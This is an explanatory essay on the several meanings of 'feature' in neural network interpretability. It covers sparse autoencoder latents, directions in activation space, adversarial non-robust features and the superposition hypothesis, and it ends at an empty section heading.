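# What "Feature" Means in Neural Network Interpretability

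## What "feature" can refer to: the text, the model's activity, or the output of a tool

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output through the numbers it computes in between. Much of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers call much of what they find inside these models "features". The word has no agreed definition. It can mean a fact about the text going into the model, a pattern in the model's activity, or a component of a separate tool for analysing that activity. The meaning varies between papers and sometimes between paragraphs of the same paper.

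Suppose a research report contains the sentence "the model has a feature for Arabic text". Its writer could mean any of these:

1. Some of the text that the model processes has the property of being in Arabic. This is an *input property*, and it holds or fails to hold whatever the model does with the text.
2. When the model processes Arabic text, its internal activity carries that property in some recognisable form. The pattern of activity is a *representation*.
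3. A tool has produced a unit that becomes active on Arabic text. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that researchers train to break the model's activity into simpler parts. One of its hidden units is a *latent*.

DeepMind's *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* draws this three-way distinction, with English text as the example, because using one word for all three can presuppose that latents mean something. Philosophers have older terms for part of the distinction, calling the thing represented the content and the internal component that carries it the vehicle. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply these terms in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* and complain that "feature" is used for both.

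Shifts between these meanings are easy to find. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the report by the AI company Anthropic that the Arabic example comes from, refers to "features" of the data, then uses the word for directions in the model's activity, and then counts the units of its autoencoders as so many thousand features. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) introduced features as meaningful concepts and, shortly afterwards, as the units of the autoencoder's hidden layer. A specialist can usually tell from context which meaning is intended, but a newcomer first needs to know what the parts are.

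### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which uses fixed arithmetic to compute new lists from the old ones. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation vector*. Activation vectors often have thousands of entries, but two entries are enough to show how they work.

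In an invented model, a token in an Arabic sentence has the activation vector (3, 4), and two tokens from English sentences have the vectors (8, −6) and (−8, 6). Neither entry alone picks out the Arabic token, since its 3 lies between −8 and 8 and its 4 lies between −6 and 6. The vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, marks a *direction*, a line through the space of all possible activation vectors. The *dot product* of an activation vector with (0.6, 0.8), found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far the activation vector extends along that direction. It is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the Arabic token, 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 0 for the first English token, and also 0 for the second. This one direction therefore separates Arabic from English in the model.

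Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers contain the *neurons* and process each position separately. A neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its weights, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. A neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1 outputs 4 for the Arabic token and 0 for both English ones. Each neuron also has an output vector, which the layer multiplies by the number the neuron outputs. If that vector is (0.5, 0), the neuron contributes 4 × (0.5, 0) = (2, 0) for the Arabic token and nothing for the others.

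The MLP layer adds this contribution to the vector that came in and leaves the rest of it standing. With no other neuron active, the Arabic token goes on to the next layer as (5, 4). The running vector is the *residual stream*, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its result back. If $h$ stands for the stream as it enters one attention layer and the MLP layer after it, then, in the simplified form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use,

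$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses an imagined case to show what such an addition can achieve. Suppose the stream has one direction for the first name Michael, another for the surname Jordan and a third for basketball. A neuron whose weights are the sum of the two name directions gets a dot product of 2 for "Michael Jordan" and 1 for "Michael Phelps". A bias of −1 turns these into 1 and 0. The neuron's output vector is the basketball direction, so the layer adds that direction to the stream for Jordan but not for Phelps. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the stream has 12,288 dimensions, and each of the 96 MLP layers has four times as many neurons, just under 50,000.

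Neurons differ from single entries of the residual stream because the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron's value matters to the computation. No step singles out one entry of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special. The values of all the neurons in an MLP layer also form an activation vector. A few directions in that vector's space coincide with a neuron's axis, while the others combine several neurons, or hundreds.

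A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several that seem unrelated. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### The "neurons" of a sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues trained a very small transformer, with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, on ordinary text. They then collected the activation vectors of those neurons at 8 billion points and trained sparse autoencoders on those vectors. An autoencoder of this kind has its own hidden units, and each computes its value much as a neuron does, with a dot product, a bias and a cut-off at zero. These units are sometimes called neurons too. Bricken and colleagues give a procedure for "dead neurons", meaning autoencoder units that have stopped activating, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates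 on Coffins* (2026) likewise describes the autoencoder's middle layer as having many more neurons than the language model's hidden layers.

The latents belong to the autoencoder, which is a separate network from the transformer. Researchers train the autoencoder after the transformer is finished, and deleting it would leave the transformer's outputs unchanged. They also choose how many latents it has. For the same 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with as few as 512 latents and as many as 131,072. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In the largest, about 65 per cent of the latents never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. "34 million features" is therefore a count of the autoencoder's latents, not of the input properties Claude represents.

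Every latent has a direction in the model's activation space, which links the two networks and lets a researcher compare the latent with the model's own neurons. The latent behind the Arabic example is labeled A/1/3450, while the transformer's neurons have labels such as A/neurons/489. The latent's direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. Neuron 489's activity correlates best with the latent's, but this neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script makes up only a small part of what activates it. Someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would hardly have noticed that the model treats Arabic differently from Russian or Korean.

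### What would show that each statement is true

The strength of the claim "the model has a feature for Arabic text" depends on the definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict a concept and also have a causal bearing on the concept's presence or expression. Under that definition, the claim is about the model and needs experiments to support it. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) define a feature as a column of the autoencoder's decoder matrix, which holds the latents' directions. Every autoencoder has features under this definition, so researchers only need to show that one of them is for Arabic text.

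The input property can be checked by looking at the text. Arabic script occupies known blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, so Bricken and colleagues could score every token by how likely it was to be Arabic script without consulting the model. By that score, 0.13 per cent of the training tokens qualified. The property is better described as "this text is in Arabic script" than "this text is in Arabic", because the latent A/1/3450 also activates on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script.

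To support a statement about a latent, researchers need a record of when it is active. Arabic script makes up 81 per cent of the tokens on which A/1/3450 fires. The share is 25 per cent where the latent is barely active and 98 per cent where its activation exceeds 5, so a strong activation is much better evidence of Arabic script than a weak one. Many latents have been studied far less. Neuronpedia, a public database, describes a latent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as "various forms of the Arabic script", a label generated by the language model GPT-4o-mini. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the latent. They want a label to predict the latent's behaviour on unseen text, including near misses.

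Neither kind of record is enough to establish a representation, because that claim is about the model. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with refusal, where a chatbot declines a request. If a layer's activations correlate with refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there. Changing the activations and observing the output supports a stronger claim, that this change has this effect under the conditions of the test.

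Bricken and colleagues intervened on the model by subtracting A/1/3450's contribution from the MLP layer's activity and letting the rest of the model run. Its predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, and the model then produced text that fitted their reading of the latent. These tests matter because the autoencoder learned only from the MLP layer's activity, with no information about how that activity affects the output. Bricken and colleagues concede that, without such tests, a latent could in theory reflect structure in the training text that is irrelevant to the network's function.

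Results about latents do not by themselves establish what the model represents. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports a latent that fires on nearly every Arabic-script prompt, whichever country the prompt names, while the best latents for single countries are far less selective. It concludes that Arabic script dominates the model's representations and overwhelms the signals for countries. That may well be right, but the selectivity scores describe latents, and the model's activity could contain a signal for a country that no single latent isolates.

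In practice, one of these statements can be true while another is false. An input can have a property that the model does not represent. One of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had to store five input properties in two dimensions, and when all five occurred often, it represented only the two most important. A latent can also stay inactive when the input has the property. A/1/3450 did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another latent for Arabic script, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

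A latent may fire reliably on a language without being specific to it. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked in Llama 3.1 8B for latents that were active in all 100 sentences of a given language. They then fed the model random tokens, which belong to no language, and nearly all the same latents were active again. Many seemed to respond to punctuation, white space and the like. Usually fewer than five latents per language were active on the sentences but not on the random tokens. For languages such as Portuguese and German, removing the top two of these from the model's activity made its predictions markedly worse on text in that language and hardly changed them on text in the others.

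English was the exception. Removing the top two English latents made almost no difference in most layers, though Llama 3.1 writes English fluently and must somehow track when to do so. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's information about English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many latents, so the few that their method identifies have little effect. If they are right, the model represents English even though the autoencoder has no distinct "English feature".

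## Hand-built features, learned feature vectors and non-robust features

Machine-learning researchers used the word "feature" long before anyone searched language models for concepts. At first it meant a measurement that people had chosen to take of each input. Later it also meant the activations that a network learns, and one influential paper applied it to any function of the input. None of these usages requires a feature to correspond to something a person could name. Handwritten digits, one of the field's standard test problems, show how these usages developed.

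### Measurements that people choose

An engineer building a digit reader by hand first decides what to measure in each scanned image. The number of enclosed holes is a good candidate, since an 8 has two, a 0 has one and a 1 has none. Others are the number of dark pixels in each row of the image and the ratio of height to width. The measurements go into a table with one row per scanned digit and one column per measurement. In this oldest usage, a feature is a column of the table and a feature vector is a whole row.

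If $\phi(x)$ is the row for image $x$, a linear model computes

$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per column. Researchers call $\phi$ the *feature map*. Suppose the columns are holes and height-to-width ratio, the weights for the answer "8" are (3, −1), and $b$ is −2. An 8 with the row (2, 1.5) scores 6 − 1.5 − 2 = 2.5, and a 0 with the row (1, 1.5) scores −0.5. The engineer can read the first weight directly: each extra hole adds 3 to the score for "8".

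The weight is readable only because the engineer picked a readable column. Support vector machines (SVMs), which held the lead on digits until 2006, show how little the method depends on this. An SVM can work from dot products between rows alone, and a shortcut called a kernel supplies those without anyone writing the rows out. For images with two measurements each, for instance,

$$(x \cdot z)^2 = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(z), \qquad \phi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2).$$

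Squaring a dot product has the same effect as adding columns for products of the measurements. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many columns, and it is widely used without anyone inspecting them.

Feature selection, the practice of discarding columns, also doesn't depend on what the columns mean. An engineer typically drops a column if the model predicts new data just as well without it. If most of the 7s happened to come from a scanner that leaves a speck in one corner, the engineer would keep the column for that corner's darkness because it helps predict which images are 7s.

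### Activations as features

In *Representation Learning*, a survey of the methods that were then replacing hand-built features, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) observed that much of the effort in applying machine learning went into "feature engineering", the work of choosing input variables by hand. They saw the need for it as a weakness of the algorithms, which could not extract the relevant information themselves. Their alternative was to let a network learn the variables. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, SVMs had reached an error rate of 1.4 per cent when deep networks overtook them in 2006. By 2012 the best network had an error rate of 0.27 per cent.

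Researchers trained early deep networks one layer at a time. They trained the first layer on unlabeled images, trained the second on the first layer's activations, and so on. They could then give the top layer's activations to an ordinary classifier such as an SVM. These activations replaced the hand-built columns, so people called them features too. Bengio and colleagues write "data representation (or features)" as if the two were synonyms, and call the components of a learned vector its features.

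A vector learned for one task can also be used for another. Methods that reuse vectors this way won two transfer learning competitions in 2011. By 2014, image researchers were routinely training linear classifiers for new tasks on the vector of activations from a late layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They judged the vector by how well the new classifier performed.

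Besides accuracy, Bengio and colleagues wanted networks to "disentangle" the causes behind an image, such as the light source, the shape of an object and the material of its surface. In what they call a distributed representation, several features together represent a concept, and each feature helps to represent many concepts, so they did not expect to find one concept per unit. Such a representation can distinguish more cases with the same number of units. Ten on-off units that vary independently can distinguish up to 1,024 cases, compared with only ten if exactly one unit is on at a time. This usage allows polysemantic units but doesn't require them, since a unit that detects only wheels would help to represent both cars and buses.

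### Rotating a feature vector

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect a meaning from each coordinate. Take a digit network whose last hidden layer has only two activations. For one image they are $h = (3, 4)$, and the output weights for "8" are $w = (1, 2)$, so the score is 3 + 8 = 11. Now rotate both vectors:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Rh = (5,\ 0), \qquad Rw = (2.2,\ 0.4).$$

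The score is 5 × 2.2 + 0 × 0.4, which is still 11. An engineer could insert this rotation just before the output weights and replace $w$ by $Rw$, and the score of every image would stay as it was, because

$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w^{\top} R^{\top} R\, h = w \cdot h.$$

Before the rotation, the second coordinate supplies 8 of the 11 points, and afterwards the first coordinate supplies all 11. So the claim that the second feature provides most of the evidence for an 8 is true of one description of the network and false of the other, and we can't tell from the network's answers which description is right.

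The rotation does preserve lengths, angles, dot products and directions. In the earlier example, with an Arabic token at (3, 4) and English ones at (8, −6) and (−8, 6), neither coordinate separated the languages. The same rotation turns the three vectors into (5, 0), (0, −10) and (0, 10), so the first coordinate alone now distinguishes Arabic from English. Changing the axes can give a coordinate a meaning or remove it without changing the information in the vector.

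The argument fails when a nonlinear step acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose the hidden layer computes $z = (3, -4)$ and then sets negative entries to zero. Without a rotation, the result is (3, 0), and the weights (1, 2) give a score of 3. If the engineer rotates $z$ before this step, it becomes (−1.4, −4.8), and the layer sets both entries to zero, so later weights cannot recover the lost information.

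A layer with such a step has a *privileged basis*, meaning that the network's arithmetic treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), this makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. The polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues found is in a layer of this type, so a privileged basis does not guarantee meaningful neurons. When a reused image vector consists of neuron outputs, the step that produced it also gives it a privileged basis, although the linear classifier on top would do equally well after any rotation.

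A transformer's residual stream does not itself have a coordinate-wise cut-off, so it can be rotated, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. *ARO* (2026) adds that the rotation must be the same from the embeddings to the output, and that RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, does not prevent it. RMSNorm divides the stream by a number that depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation does not change.

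Trained models nevertheless end up with unusual axes. One suspected cause is Adam, a common training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the given axes differently from rotated ones. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports this explanation and adds that the separate gains some models apply to each entry after normalisation also single out axes. Unusual statistics do not give these coordinates a meaning, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that earlier work had not shown what kind of direction they select.

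### Any function of the input

A much broader definition comes from research on adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations often change patterns that people cannot see but that predict the right answer. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as bugs that better models would not have.

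They define a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers, $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A measure of how furry an image looks is a feature under this definition, and so is a weighted sum of all the pixels that looks like static when someone displays the weights. (Elhage and colleagues later rejected a definition this broad.) In the simplest case there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with $y$, so that the product of the two averages at least $\rho$ over the data:

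$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ \ge\ \rho.$$

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ \ge\ \gamma.$$

For example, suppose $f$ is always +1 or −1 on the data and matches the label on 90 per cent of images. Its usefulness, the average of $y \cdot f(x)$, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can lower $y \cdot f(x)$ by at most 0.1 on any image, the average stays at 0.7 or above, and $f$ is robustly useful. If the attacker can lower it by 2 on every image, the average falls to −1.2, so $f$ now points towards the wrong class on average. Ilyas and colleagues call $f$ in this second case a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards a network for relying on anything that correlates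 with the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse the correlation.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Nobody can list all the functions that predict the labels of a set of photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to find them. They treated the activations of a deep classifier's last hidden layer as its features, the same vector that other researchers reuse for new tasks.

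"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that starts with a network trained to withstand adversarial attacks. For each training image, the procedure takes an unrelated image, adjusts its pixels until the network gives it nearly the same activation vector as the training image, and assigns it the training image's label. The adjustment minimises the distance between whole vectors. Rotating the activation space does not change this distance, so the method does not require individual coordinates to be meaningful.

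A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images correctly classified 85.4 per cent of normal test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under a weak attack it got 48.2 per cent right, compared with 4.5 per cent for a network trained on the original images. When the activation vectors came from an ordinary network instead, accuracy was 87.7 per cent on normal images and 0.8 per cent under attack. Ilyas and colleagues had changed how easily an attacker could fool the resulting network by changing only the training images.

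The better-known experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it to match. On CIFAR-10, the permitted change, if spread evenly, was less than 1 per cent of the brightness range for each pixel value, so a person looking at the new training set would see ordinary photographs with incorrect labels.

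They made two versions. In the first, the wrong class was random. In the second, every class received the label of the next class in the list, so that all the dogs became "frogs". They trained new networks on each version and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
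| Altered images, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The results on Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because its nine classes are very uneven in size. Of the 203 ImageNet categories grouped into them, 118 are kinds of dog.

The last row shows the most surprising result. In that training set, the images labelled "frog" showed dogs, and their only connection with frogs was the slight alteration. Someone who learned from the visible content would call every dog a frog and get every test image wrong, but the network identified 43.7 per cent of the test images correctly. It must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in real photographs of frogs.

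### Replies and rival explanations

Three months later, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with responses. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling effect, so the disagreement was about how to interpret it.

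The alterations may contain faint traces of visible properties. If a function is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attacker might be able to shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the function starts out unrelated to the label, but every alteration moves it 0.1 towards the label, and a network could learn that small correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier that used only ten provably robust functions. After training on the random-label set, it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images, so visible properties account for part of the random-label result. After training on the next-class set, it reached only 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. In that set, a shift of 0.1 is too small to make the function match the new label, because a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9. Goh concluded that non-robust features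 plausibly drive most of the accuracy in the next-class experiment.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial examples work like this. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data. These alterations fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for the standard method. In the next-class experiment, networks trained on images altered this way scored 2.5 per cent on correctly labelled images, because they had learned to label each image as the next class, for example labelling dogs as frogs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out bugs, only to show that fixing bugs would not be enough. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accordingly separates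 alterations that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs".

Nakkiran's repetition of the original experiment also qualifies one of its claims. Ilyas and colleagues had found that their networks learned the invisible pattern better than the visible one. Nakkiran found the same with one type of attack, by 33.2 to 27.3 per cent. With another, the networks learned the visible pattern better, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent. Networks could learn the invisible patterns in both cases, but which pattern they learned better depended on the type of attack.

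The definition held up less well than the experiments. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every data set has non-robust features under it. For any robust function, we can define a second one that agrees with it on every image that can occur in the data but has the opposite sign on slightly altered images that never occur. The second function is just as useful as the first, but an attacker can reverse its sign by altering the image slightly. It counts as a feature because every function does, yet we learn nothing about photographs from its existence.

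*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes another loophole. Averaging a useful, robust function with a useless one that is easy to manipulate can produce a function that is useful and non-robust, even though all the useful information comes from the robust part. Such functions cannot explain the next-class result, because the alterations would reverse only the useless part, and the network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong class. The experiments therefore support a more specific claim than the definition can express, as Engstrom and colleagues acknowledged.

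Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that the alterations were unnecessary. He trained a network on handwritten digits until it was 99.1 per cent accurate, then ran it on pictures of clothing and labelled each picture with the digit the network predicted. A dress, for instance, might be labelled an 8. A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and these incorrect labels, correctly classified 91 per cent of handwritten digits.

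Wallace interprets this as a special case of distillation, in which the labels carry information about the network that produced them and the second network recovers part of what the first had learned. Engstrom and colleagues reply that what passes between the networks is a set of useful features. They add that labels which agree with a network are not always sufficient, because the labels on Nakkiran's altered images also agreed with the network used to produce the images, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. Under either interpretation, the second digit reader is accurate because it learned patterns that a person could hardly have identified as digit-like in a picture of a dress.

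In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) test how general these invisible, non-robust features are. They call a feature "truly useful" only if it helps under several kinds of training. They built image sets containing only robust or only non-robust features, both extracted from networks trained on labels. They then trained new networks on these sets in four ways, three of which use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. For each way, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is a good reason to doubt that such features capture much about the objects in the images, but it doesn't contradict the finding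 that classifiers trained on labels rely on them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. If a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, and an attacker can shift one property by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. Toy networks with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, they had only indirect evidence. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately. They suggest that relabelled images can teach a new network because the alterations activate combinations of useful circuits. On this account, the noise-like pattern is a side effect of many ordinary representations, whereas Ilyas and colleagues took it to be a property of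 the data. The accuracy results of the relabelling experiments are compatible with both explanations.

### The older usages today

In all these usages, a feature is useful if it helps with prediction. A column is worth including in the table if it improves predictions on new cases. A learned vector is good if a simple classifier can use it to predict accurately, and a function is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label. The usages differ in how features relate to the model. An engineer can choose columns before any model exists, while a learned vector is always some network's activity. A function in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues may predict the label even if no classifier uses it, so they use a separate symbol for the set of features that a given classifier has learned.

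None of the tests requires a person to understand the feature. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation limited to ears and tails, for example, would leave out part of what determines the answer. The relabelling results support this for image classifiers of that period, but they do not show how much of a language model's behaviour depends on comparable patterns.

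The older usages are still part of everyday work. Engineers who build spam filters still compute columns such as the presence of certain email headers, and companies keep such columns in shared databases called feature stores. Researchers still train linear classifiers on "learned features", meaning whole activation vectors, as Li and colleagues did to score their networks. One paper can also use the word in two senses. Gorton and Lewis use "feature maps" to mean grids of activations in their image classifier, with 256 to 2,048 numbers at each position, as is usual for such networks. They also write about "features" in superposition, which are single properties, each with its own direction.

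Researchers also still define a feature as a function, but they often illustrate the definition with much narrower examples. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) formally defines a useful feature as a learned function that correlates with a class, then describes it intuitively as a single property or concept, such as "cat ears". The non-robust features in its title satisfy the formal definition, but on their own they generally look like noise to people.

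## The definition of a feature in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022)

Interpretability researchers took their narrower sense of "feature" from an attempt to understand InceptionV1, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, one neuron at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, much as cells are the unit of living things, and that they correspond to directions in a layer's activations. They called the proposal speculative because many researchers doubted that networks contain meaningful units.

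Olah and colleagues' glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which is as broad as the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. In practice they meant a neuron or a combination of neurons, and they claimed that most of these respond to something a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Their best evidence came from curve-detecting neurons, which responded to artificial curves as well as to curves in photographs. When they rotated a picture, one neuron's activity faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

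Other neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One of them, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, they got whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle visual property they share. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting a network's weights, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

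### The superposition hypothesis

InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that detects cars and little else, responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the information about cars is instead spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and suggested that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs can still be distinguished in later layers as long as they don't appear together. This was the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons for several years, though by 2026 some researchers interpreted the cat and car evidence differently.

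"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) turned the suggestion into a general hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, few of them are active together and the interference stays small.

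All this presupposes that features are directions in the first place. Elhage and colleagues call this assumption the *linear representation hypothesis*, and they split it into two parts. Decomposability means that one can describe a network's activity in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. Linearity means that each feature $f_i$ has a direction $W_i$, and that several active features simply add up:

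$$x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2} + \dots$$

Here $x_{f_1}$ is how strongly the feature $f_1$ is present. "Toy Models of Superposition" gives each feature one direction and one strength. Later work broadened the meaning of "linear" to include features that need two dimensions.

Part of the evidence that features are directions was an old result about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument is that directions are efficient to read, because a neuron starts by taking a dot product and so can pick out in one step a property that lies along a direction. A property stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to retrieve.

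The hypothesis is hard to test because whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, describes an example in a comment published with the paper. Other researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Using a small nonlinear network, they could recover from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear methods failed, which seemed to count against the hypothesis. Olah predicted that a different set of features would be linear. Nanda then found that the model, which plays both sides, represents a square as "my colour" or "opponent's colour", which a linear method can recover.

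Nanda regards the episode as a risky prediction that succeeded, and he is right that it was risky, since Olah made it before the evidence supported it. But "this square is black" and "this square is mine" are both valid properties of an Othello game, and anyone who had fixed the list of features beforehand would have recorded the prediction as a failure.

### Three working definitions

In "Zoom In", the neuron that responds to both cats and cars was itself a feature, a "polysemantic" one. "Toy Models of Superposition" uses "feature" for the separate things that such a neuron mixes together. Elhage and colleagues found the word hard to define in this sense and considered three possible definitions.

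One definition that "Toy Models of Superposition" considers, following Ilyas and colleagues, counts *any function of the input* as a feature. This leaves nothing out, but it treats cat + car and cat − car as features on a par with cat and car. There is little mathematical reason to prefer one pair over the other, since half the sum of the mixtures is cat and half their difference is car. Yet Elhage and colleagues thought that cat and car were features in a way that the mixtures were not, because the units they had observed seemed to be basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and similar ones formed repeatedly across models.

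"Toy Models of Superposition" also considers defining a feature as *a property that people can understand*. This definition fits all of the paper's motivating examples, but it seems too narrow. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might rely on an important chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. It would be odd to say that the structure became a feature of AlphaFold's input only once somebody understood it.

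"Toy Models of Superposition" was written with a definition in mind that avoids both problems. It defines features as "properties of the input" that a "sufficiently large" network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curve detectors qualify because vision models above a certain size reliably have them. "Cat face" and "car front" are known from a neuron that responds to both, and the hope is that a large enough model would give each its own neuron. The definition doesn't mention human understanding, and it excludes the combination of cat and car if no large network would dedicate a neuron to it.

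Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular, and they add a complication in a footnote. They expected that even an arbitrarily large model might keep many of its features in superposition. The definition therefore requires only that, for each feature, networks above some size give that feature a neuron. The required size may differ from one feature to the next, so no single network has to be big enough for all features at once. This definition is helpful for curves, since researchers can find the neurons in real networks. It is unhelpful, they concede, for the much more common case of features that researchers only suspect or observe only in superposition.

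"Toy Models of Superposition" does not insist on its definition, and warns against committing to any definition of "feature" too early. It cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose *Proofs and Refutations* follows a mathematical definition through repeated revision.

### Packing five inputs into two dimensions

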